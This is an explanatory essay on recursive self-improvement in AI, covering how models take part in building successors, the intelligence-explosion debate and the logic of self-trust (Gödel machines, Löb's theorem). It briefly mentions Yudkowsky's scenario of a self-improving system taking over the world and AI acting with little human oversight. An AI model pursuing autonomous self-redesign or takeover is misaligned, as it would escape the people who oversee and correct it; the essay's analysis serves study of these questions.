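# Recursive self-improvement: how AI that redesigns itself could speed up its own development, and what might limit it

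## What is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a repeated process in which an AI system helps make a better AI system, which is in turn better at making the next one. Each system is a *generation*, and the system it helps produce is its *successor*, whether that is a modified copy or a newly trained model. Interest in RSI comes mostly from the hypothesis that if every generation makes the next one sooner or better, progress might keep accelerating and bring very large gains in a short time. This outcome is usually called an *intelligence explosion*, and researchers disagree about whether it would happen.

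Parts of the process already exist. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both have their current models write code and run experiments for new ones, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). People still choose the goals. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention but could do so "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

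### Four things that go by similar names

Suppose a language model is good at making programs run faster, and an online shop uses it to speed up its checkout page. The model has improved the page, but its own capabilities haven't changed. Much of what people find impressive in AI, including new mathematical proofs, is also improvement to something other than the model itself, and it doesn't count as self-improvement however much of it the model does.

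If a model rewrites its standing instructions and then makes fewer mistakes with dates, the system has improved itself once, provided the change lasts. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes local improvement, which revises behaviour within one episode and then disappears, from persistent adaptation, which carries over into later use. A chatbot that criticises its first draft and writes a better one has made only a local improvement, because it uses more computation on that answer but meets the next question unchanged. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) also includes persistence in its definition of RSI, which requires that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the modification, and use the revised system for later work and further improvement.

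Making fewer mistakes with dates, though, will hardly help the system find its next improvement. The process compounds only if each cycle adds to the capacity for further improvement, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats as the defining feature of recursive self-improvement. By that definition, a rise in the share of a laboratory's work done by AI is weak evidence on its own, because the extra work may not make the next cycle any easier.

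A self-improvement loop can run with people involved in every important decision or in almost none. The same paper uses the phrase "autonomous recursive self-improvement" only when AI systems generate, evaluate and implement most of the changes themselves. Autonomy and compounding can occur separately, though public argument often treats them as one thing. Each generation of models may speed up work on the next in a laboratory full of people, while an unattended program may alter itself for a month, make a few easy gains and end up no better at altering itself. In one automated training experiment, a system named A-Evolve-Training tried different training approaches on a language model, using earlier results to choose later experiments. After four cycles it had raised the model's test scores slightly, according to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*.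 Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, objected that systems which improve through feedback have existed for decades, and that autonomous research is far harder to build.

### How developers make a model, and where a model can take part

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on learned numbers called *weights*. Developers gather and clean data, mostly text and computer code. A training program then feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error, repeating this over trillions of words. This stage, *pre-training*, produces a network that can continue almost any text plausibly. In *fine-tuning*, developers train it further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement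 learning, in which the network attempts tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a test, and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. After that the weights usually stay fixed, so a model does not normally learn anything lasting from its conversations, and improving the model itself generally requires another round of training.

People usually use a model with a *scaffold*, or harness, which is an ordinary program that gives the model tools, memory and a way of working, so that it can open files, run code, keep notes and try again. A model with such a scaffold is an *agent*. AI development also depends on *compute*, the amount of calculation available for training models, running them or doing experiments. In practice, this means specialised chips, electricity and time. A full training run takes too much compute to repeat for every idea, so researchers try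 changes on small models first and keep those that look likely to work at full size.

OpenAI describes AI development as a chain of steps. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and put the successful ideas into a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest.

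A model can act on nearly every link. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, list systems that revise their own outputs, adapt their own harnesses, train on data they generate and conduct AI research. These activities vary a good deal in how soon they benefit the system. Changes to the harness are quickest, since an agent can rewrite its own tools and run the new version within minutes. Work on data takes longer, because a model can write training examples, throw out bad ones or grade the answers of another model in training, but nothing changes until somebody trains on the result.

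AI can improve the training program in the same way. In 2024 Sakana AI, a Japanese laboratory working with Oxford and Cambridge, had language models invent better ways to train language models. One of them wrote DiscoPOP, an algorithm for adjusting a model towards preferred answers. Models can also propose experiments, run them, monitor them for crashes and analyse the results. Compute is probably the slowest part to improve. Better code gets more out of existing chips immediately. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also includes chip designs and manufacturing processes among the things AI could improve, but new ones take years to reach a data centre.

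Accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI agree that people still matter most in choosing what to do, though each company is describing its own products. Anthropic divides model building into engineering and research. It reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its choice of goals. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of their output.

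### What "self" refers to

*From AGI to ASI* treats the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" as purely structural, meaning that the process acts on itself, so "auto-improvement" would work as well. The word implies nothing about consciousness or identity. This definition still doesn't specify what the process includes.

In the narrowest sense of recursive self-improvement, a program edits its own code. A wider sense covers a line of models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had this in mind when he wrote that "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it", quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Strictly speaking, these models don't improve themselves, because each helps make a different model, with different weights, that then replaces it. In the widest sense, the system that improves itself is a whole laboratory,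 including its staff, agents, automated tests and machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also allows for this arrangement and says that recursive improvement does not require one AI to rewrite itself.

Recursive self-improvement seems somewhat less strange when it is defined that broadly. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, points out that smiths used iron to make more and better iron, and that railways carried the materials for laying more railway. The essay calls this weak recursion, in which a technology is a key input to more and better versions of itself. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own, which has never happened as far as the author knows. The distinction is useful but leaves a large gap, because weak recursion covers most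 of industrial history and nothing yet meets the strong definition. A definition based on compounding falls between the two. It includes a laboratory where people still do some of the work, as long as each generation of the technology makes the next one easier to produce.

Companies have not settled on one meaning either. Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report, found definitions ranging from any AI feedback on model improvement to fully autonomous work. Anthropic's June 2026 essay used a strict definition, an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and added that "we are not there yet". In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the term to a much weaker idea in Anthropic's own research agenda, AI that helps speed up AI research. Clark has since used both senses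 and distinguished between them. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes him on a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its successor alone, and a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity compounds.

OpenAI treats RSI as a matter of degree, writing of "progress toward" it and of "full RSI". In September 2026 it announced one stage, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. By March 2028 it wants to reach another, an automated researcher that would set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said in March 2026 that "every successive model is built by the one before it", and added that the process was not yet fully automated.

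*RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI's report of "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems", while Anthropic writes that RSI has not arrived. The two companies could still agree on all the facts.

### A short history of the term

The idea of recursive self-improvement predates the term. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, writing a simple "child machine" and educating it instead of writing a program to imitate an adult mind. He compared the search for a good child machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and expected it to be faster. He also wrote that a machine could help make up its own programs. In this scheme, however, a person selects the machines, and the child machine learns without having to design its replacement.

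In 1965, I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing during World War II, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design even better machines. He called the expected result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

The term "recursive self-improvement" came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, who used it with his idea of a "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which dates this work to 2001 and 2007, Yudkowsky meant self-improvement that compounds because it expands a system's capacity to improve as well as its performance at tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

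For years, recursive self-improvement (RSI) was mainly a topic for people who wrote about the far future of AI. That changed in 2026. Anthropic published its essay on the subject in June, Sakana AI set up an RSI Lab to redesign AI development using AI, and investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into a start-up named Recursive Superintelligence, as Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports. On 6 September the programmer Simon Willison joked that it was "RSI day at OpenAI" and noted that the company's post on research acceleration did not even spell out the acronym (Willison, 2026). By 30 November Anthropic required a 14-day wait before any new frontier model could help improve later ones.

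The meaning shifted as the term spread. In Ta Nea's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), Trishan Panch, who teaches at Harvard's school of public health, says engineers use it to mean the automation of research tasks: writing software, choosing training data, running experiments and diagnosing errors. He contrasts this with the popular picture of a malicious program that remakes its own mind overnight.

### One turn of the loop

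Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 hours of chip time a week for experiments. Each experiment trains a small model for 10 hours, so the laboratory can run 100 a week. Its current model, A, rewrites the training program so that each experiment takes 8 hours, and the laboratory can now run 125. Researchers use the extra 25 to find a better mix of data for teaching a model to program, and they train the next model, B, on that mix. B is a better programmer than A, so it finds savings that A missed and cuts the time per experiment to 6 hours. The laboratory can then run 166 experiments a week to develop the next model, C.

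Anthropic has measured something close to the difference between A and B. At each release, it gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that these multiples depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that they are not real-world training speed-ups. The comparison between models is better evidence than the multiples themselves, and it makes the step from A to B look realistic. The test cannot show how much of the later model's skill came from work done by earlier Claudes.

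In the invented laboratory, the loop sped up because A cut the running time by a fifth and B then cut it by a quarter. The loop could as easily have slowed or stopped. The extra 25 experiments might not have revealed any way to make a better programmer. Or A might already have made the easy savings, so that B, though more capable, only cut the time from 8 hours to 7.6, and the laboratory gained 6 experiments a week instead of 41.

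## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion hold?

The loop in that invented laboratory sped up only because of the numbers chosen for it. Good thought the outcome followed from reasoning alone. In his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he wrote that once such a machine existed there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His argument has five steps, though he leaves the fourth unstated:

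1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those better machines can design machines that are better still, and so on.
5. So machine intelligence will explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

If the machine beats people at all intellectual work, it's a better designer than they are, because design is intellectual work. If people designed it, it can also design something better than itself, because a better designer can make a machine better than the best one people could have made. The same reasoning applies to its successor, which is a better designer than the machine that made it.

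Even if every machine improves on the one before, the improvements could shrink so quickly that the machines never pass a certain level. In the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each number is larger than the last, but none reaches 2.

### Chalmers's stricter version

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), broke the argument into smaller claims, so that an opponent would have to say which of them fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

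1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He concludes that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument allows for much slower progress than "explosion" suggests. All three premises are also qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

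Chalmers argues that human-level AI is achievable because the brain is a machine, which engineers could eventually simulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. In 2010, he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

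The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since parents can't have cleverer children just by getting better at reproducing. Brain simulation isn't extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Language models come from machine learning, and developers have extended them repeatedly, so this premise has probably held up. Someone could still reject it by arguing that human intelligence lies at or near a peak, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped there.

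He argues from AI+ to AI++ by induction. Suppose the first AI+ exceeds its creator by some ratio, say 10%. If every system in the line can create a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio, the line eventually passes any given level, including AI++. This assumes the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

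The thesis doesn't have to hold forever. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, as in Chalmers's example, then 49 generations, each 10% more intelligent than the last, are enough to reach it. Chalmers wrote that denying the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument, and he later expressed mild disappointment that none of the commentators in a journal symposium on his paper had focused on it.

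### How the size and timing of gains change the result

Suppose a system starts at a level of 1 and each generation takes two years. If every successor is 10% better than its maker, the level reaches about 2.6 after ten generations (20 years) and about 117 after fifty (100 years). Now suppose each gain is half the previous one, so the first successor is 10% better than its maker, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The level is 1.20 after four generations and never passes 1.22. Every successor still improves on its maker, as Good's reasoning requires, but there is no explosion. This would still be recursive self-improvement in the broad sense of Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which includes loops whose gains quickly fizzle.

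Gains can also shrink so slowly that the level has no ceiling, though growth may still be very slow. For example, if each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number, the gains run 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, and the level would take about 620 generations to double.

Time per generation matters just as much. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). Chalmers combines this schedule with a constant 10% gain per generation, so the level of intelligence passes every finite value before the four years are up. He adds that physics would stop the process somewhere. If the gains also halve, starting from 10%, the level rises 21% in the same four years.

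| Gain in each generation | Time for each generation | Level after 20 years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years | 2.6 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | 2 years | 1.21 |
| 10% | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, … | Passes every finite level before year 4 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, … | 1.21, reached by year 4 |
| 10% | 2 years, then 10% longer each time | About 2 |

In the last row, the percentage gain never falls, but each successor takes 10% longer to build than the one before, so the level rises in a straight line, by about 0.05 a year, and doesn't accelerate. Large improvements from one generation of AI to the next are therefore weak evidence for an explosion unless we also know how long each generation takes to build.

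### Can intelligence be treated as one quantity?

All these calculations treat intelligence as a single number, but it isn't clear what 10% more intelligence would mean. A system might be excellent at programming but poor at judging which programs are worth writing.

Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't need a single general intelligence. He replaces it with two capacities, G and H. G is any ability that, as it grows, brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems with more of it. Programming might be one. H is some ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If G compounds, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H, then H will rise too. A system doesn't need to get better at H itself, provided it gets better at building other systems that are good at H.

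This leaves two empirical questions: whether any ability really does help to increase itself in this way, and how much other capacities improve along with it. Chalmers thinks the capacity to do science is more likely to improve with it than the capacity to be happy.

The argument also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. A quantity that grows from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000 is exploding, but its logarithm rises steadily from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3. Chalmers accepts that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He asks only that the measure match what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent". Muehlhauser (2012) adopts a definition from Yudkowsky that doesn't rely on human test scores. It defines intelligence as an agent's power to steer the world towards its preferences, across many domains, divided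 by the resources it uses. This makes the idea clearer, but nobody has a way to measure it directly.

El Louadi (2025), a sceptic, argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that research effort is bringing diminishing returns. He cites annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But no model can score above 100%, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached the top, whatever was happening to the models' abilities. He also correctly notes that nobody had observed sustained and autonomous self-improvement by November 2025, but this doesn't rule out a process that is supposed to begin only after AI reaches some level of skill.

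### Chollet: intelligence depends on its setting

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, raised a much-discussed objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that general intelligence does not exist, and that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. According to the summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, the environment is currently the bottleneck. On this view, improving the brain alone gains little. Chollet doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and he notes that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence.

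Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts that no method of reasoning works in every conceivable world, but argues that an AI only has to work in this one, where the past is a guide to the future.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with coins. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and useless for most others. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads from the flips seen so far. After a couple of hundred flips, it does almost as well on that coin, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person can notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule can't do. None of these predictors is good at everything, but some are plainly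 more general than others. Yudkowsky makes the same comparison between people and octopuses, noting that only people can walk on the Moon.

His example against the importance of culture is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Human players learn from teachers and a huge stock of recorded games, but AlphaGo Zero used neither and became far stronger than any human by playing against itself for three days. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without inherited knowledge, but Go is an unusually favourable case. Because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, the program could play enormous numbers of games and get an exact result from each. Many decisions in AI research don't produce an exact result to learn from.

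Another of Chollet's arguments doesn't depend on what intelligence is. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he claims that science advances at a linear pace, even though the number of scientists grows exponentially and each result helps with the next. Since science is already a system that improves itself, he expects a self-improving AI to stagnate too. In an interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but thinks it doesn't explode, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He also rejects the growing number of published papers as evidence of faster progress, because it measures the resources that science consumes.

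The history of science is only partly comparable. The number of scientists grew but their brains stayed much the same, whereas in the AI case the researchers themselves would improve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky therefore takes the key issue to be the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much further improvement comes from using better thinking to improve the thinker. Chollet's argument still has some force, because it shows how much extra effort a field can absorb without speeding up. The strength of his argument depends on his claim that progress is linear, which requires a way to measure the importance of discoveries, a task at least as hard as measuring intelligence.

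### Thorstad: fast growth usually fades

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence. He objects to the next step, that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the human level. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, because fast growth often slows. For example, a 1960 model of world population extrapolated from past growth and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

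Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest discoveries are made first, and each later one takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Computer chips kept improving on schedule from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold. Cleverer researchers wouldn't escape the problem, he argues, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who is looking. Even without this effect, a single bottleneck can limit overall progress. If engineers make nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous and can't speed up the remaining tenth, the program runs only ten times faster.

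He also criticizes Chalmers's thin evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had written that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as the one between Turing and an average person, can make the difference between inventing a computer and inventing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that high returns would last through many generations. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and didn't design computers.

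This criticism of the Turing example seems right to me in substance, and proportional gains remain an assumption.

Another part of his case is weaker. Thorstad reports that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in the Elo ratings of programs that play chess and Go. But Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. Linear gains in Elo therefore mean exponential growth in those odds.

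Falling research productivity doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion either, because effort can grow faster than difficulty. Chips kept improving through that eighteenfold fall because companies spent far more and hired far more people. In a self-improvement loop, better AI would supply the extra effort, and estimates of the returns to research are meant to show whether it would supply enough. Chalmers adds that even if gains in intelligence shrink, a limited gain combined with a large increase in speed would produce some of the effects of an explosion. Thorstad argues only for low confidence in sustained growth over several orders of magnitude, so AI could make AI R&D ten times faster for a few years without proving him wrong.

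### Hanson: progress comes from many inventors

The economist Robin Hanson debated the subject with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In Yudkowsky's scenario, as Haggstrom (2013) summarises it, an AI that is better than people at building AI quickly makes a smarter one. Within weeks or even hours, this leads to a system that can take over the world.

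Hanson expected something more like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thought many people would improve different technologies over decades or centuries, each providing a starting point for others, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. If capability consists mostly of many small pieces of knowledge that inventors share, one project will struggle to get far ahead of everyone else.

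Two answers from Yudkowsky's 2017 reply to Chollet also apply here. Humans have enormously more power over their surroundings than chimpanzees do, which he attributes to a larger brain running better "software". AlphaGo Zero surpassed the accumulated knowledge of human players without using any of it. Language models fit Hanson's picture better, because they depend on what people had already written and several competing companies make them. Neither side's evidence is decisive, because a model that learned from shared knowledge might later produce its own.

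Much of this disagreement is about where acceleration would happen. If a thousand firms' tools help improve one another, progress could compound across the economy without any one machine redesigning itself.

### Salvaggio: a loop needs something outside it

Eryk Salvaggio raises a related problem in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (17 November 2026). Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" is, and argues that a completely closed loop would behave like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. AI agents are usually instances of the same trained model, so they tend to converge on the same tasks. Self-improvement needs a source of variety and a way to judge the results.

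Models have improved quickly at coding and mathematics partly because reinforcement learning suits tasks whose answers a program can check. Salvaggio doubts that progress on these tasks brings the other abilities a model would need to improve itself. He cites an experiment in which agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and the human researchers graded the agents' work. The agents could do the engineering but did poorly at the rest of the research. They didn't make good use of feedback and persisted with approaches that had obviously failed.

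The simplest reply is that the loop doesn't have to be closed, since a laboratory can get variety and judgements from staff, users and experiments. The objection is much stronger against a system that improves itself without people. Even there, one can reply that the experiment covers only the models of mid-2026, as Salvaggio anticipates. The main issue is whether training on checkable tasks also improves a model's choice of questions, which is a case of the link between G and H. If it doesn't, AI could make the engineering very fast but leave people to decide what to try.

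### What logic can settle and what needs measurement

Some of the argument is true by definition or by arithmetic, so no experiment could refute it. For example, if each system in a line exceeds its maker by the same ratio, the line will eventually pass any level. Whether "general intelligence" is a good concept and where to draw the boundary of the "self" are also conceptual questions. Proponents don't need to settle either one, because the argument still works if programming ability replaces intelligence and a whole laboratory replaces the single machine.

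Only measurement can show whether the ratio holds. To test the proportionality thesis directly, researchers would give successive generations of AI the same design task, with the same compute and starting point, and compare the successors they produce. They would also have to record how long each generation took and whether its other abilities improved along with its design skill. A handful of generations would still be a small sample, and good results from them could mislead in the same way as the Turing example.

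The qualification "absent defeaters" partly concerns choices, which neither logic nor a benchmark can settle in advance. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an explosion was motivation, because people might decide not to build the next system, or the systems might be disinclined to create successors.

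## How well must a system understand itself to redesign itself?

One objection to recursive self-improvement is that a system would need a complete model of itself, and nothing can contain such a model. The model would be part of the system, so it would have to include a model of the model, and so on without end. Similarly, a perfectly detailed map of a country, drawn on the ground there, would have to include itself.

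The objection fails for programs, because a program can store a description of the rest of itself and use that description twice. The mathematician John von Neumann worked this out in the late 1940s while studying how a machine could copy itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes his design. The machine has a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates tapes without interpreting them, a controller that runs the other two in order, and a tape that describes all three parts but not itself. The copier makes two copies of the tape. The constructor follows one to build a new constructor, copier and controller, and the controller attaches the other to the new machine. The new machine then has its own tape, so it can reproduce too.

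A *quine*, a program that prints its own source code, uses the same trick. It holds a template of itself as data and prints the template with a copy of the template inserted into it.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version in 1938, known as his second recursion theorem. For any procedure *f* that turns one program into another and always finishes, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. In effect, a programmer can write any program as if it had access to its own source code. If *f* turns each program into one that prints that program's text, *e* is a quine. If *f* turns each program into one that simulates that program for a fixed number of steps, *e* simulates itself for that many steps. The limit is needed because a program that began by simulating itself in full would never finish the simulation.

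The theorem also implies that no automatic procedure can improve the answers of every program, because any *f* leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged.

A quine can reproduce its own code without understanding it, much as a person can copy a text in a language they can't read. With a neural network, the gap between copying and understanding is wide. An agent running on a model with public weights could download the file, copy it and change any number in it, but nothing in the file shows what the change would do. Zhang and colleagues add that a model's weights are far larger than its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Better tools could let the agent read the file in pieces, but it would still have to work out which changes help.

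### Proof before every change: the Gödel machine

The most demanding answer is to prove that a change will help before making it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that works this way and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, possibly a bad one, that deals with the outside world. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe:

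- how each instruction changes the state of the hardware
- the program's own initial code
- what is known about the environment, which can include probabilities
- the costs of computing and acting, and the rewards that certain inputs bring
- the rules of arithmetic, logic and probability
- the goal, in the form of a utility function

A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

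*u* = E[ *r*(now) + *r*(now + 1) + … + *r*(*T*) ]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at step *t*, *T* is the last step, and E is the expected value given the present state of the machine and its environment. Searching for proofs delays other rewards, so this function accounts for the time the search takes.

The proof searcher runs many small proof-writing programs and gives more time to those with a higher initial probability. Each program can also propose code that would rewrite the machine. The machine runs that code only if it has proved that switching to it at a given time gives higher expected utility than carrying on as it is. The new code may then replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

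Until the machine switches to a rewrite, it keeps searching for better ones. A proof that switching now is better than continuing therefore also shows that switching is better than waiting for whatever the search would find later. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal". His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and the rewrite is optimal only relative to those axioms and the chosen utility function. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that the rewritten machine is the best one possible.

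Some proofs would be easy. Suppose a machine earns rewards by pressing a lever, but its problem solver begins with a very long preparation phase. A short proof could show that the machine should skip the preparation and start pressing.

Improvements in AI R&D are harder to prove. In the invented laboratory, someone might prove that model A's faster training program gives the same results as the old one. But nobody knows how to prove that a new mix of data will produce a model that programs better, because that depends on facts about language and training that nobody has written down as axioms. Hibbard (2014) adds in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that axioms about the environment must include assumed probabilities, so proofs that rest on them are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

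The search would also be far too slow. Schmidhuber shows that it takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest suitable proof-writing program would take alone, but the constant is one divided by that program's initial probability. If the language has ten equally likely instructions and the program is thirty instructions long, the constant is 10³⁰. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 30,000 years for every step of that program. The machine could rewrite its search to make it faster, but it would first have to find a proof using the original slow search.

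Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine with limited resources can't benefit from improvements it can't prove useful within those limits. That would exclude nearly every improvement anyone has made to neural networks. Later programs named after the Gödel machine test their changes instead of proving them useful.

### Löb's theorem and the problem of trusting a successor

Proof is still attractive because small risks add up over many generations. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of introducing a serious hidden flaw, 100 rewrites have only a 37% chance of avoiding one. A proof that each successor is safe would remove this risk, provided the axioms were true. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether an agent could prove this about a successor that reasons by the same rules. They found that a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 was an obstacle.

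A consistent proof system can't prove in advance that everything it proves is true. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives the formal version, which applies to any system strong enough to do basic arithmetic. If such a system proves "if X has a proof, then X is true", then it also proves X. For example, if a system could prove that any proof of 0 = 1 would be correct, it could also prove 0 = 1 and would therefore be inconsistent.

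The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then X is true".
2. If L has a proof, the system can also prove that L has a proof. Putting these together, it can prove X. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L has a proof, then X has a proof".
3. Suppose it also proves "if X has a proof, then X is true". Then it proves "if L has a proof, then X is true", which is L.
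4. L therefore has a proof, and so does X.

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, and it could build a successor with the same axioms and the same rule but a faster search. The agent can prove that its successor will act only on a proof of safety. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, it must also prove that if there is a proof that an action is safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. It would therefore have to be able to prove the safety of everything its successor might do, which defeats much of the purpose of building a better reasoner. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) notes that a machine rewriting its own code is in the same position, because it can't even establish that its reasoning before the change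 is sound.

One way out is to give the successor weaker axioms, which the parent can prove sound, but each generation then reasons less powerfully than the last, and eventually the axioms can't be weakened further. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two endless lines of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below a fixed strength, though both have strange features. In one, the agents can prove that standard set theory contains a contradiction, a claim few mathematicians believe. In the other, trust depends on a number the agents can't know, which falls by one at each step, and it isn't clear what this number would mean for a real machine.

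Weaver suggests letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first agent still takes every action. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean protecting some of its code from rewriting, which makes trust easier but limits what the machine can improve. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and it offers two that avoid this. Even with a safe logic, how an agent would use it to recognise a better successor remains an open question.

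Another approach is *Vingean reflection*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in which an agent reasons about a more capable successor without predicting its individual actions. If the agent could predict every action, it would gain little from building the successor. It could instead check a general fact, such as that the successor's motors move only after its proof checker has accepted a proof. This approach identifies the kind of assurance the agent needs, but doesn't yet justify concluding that a statement is true because the successor has proved it.

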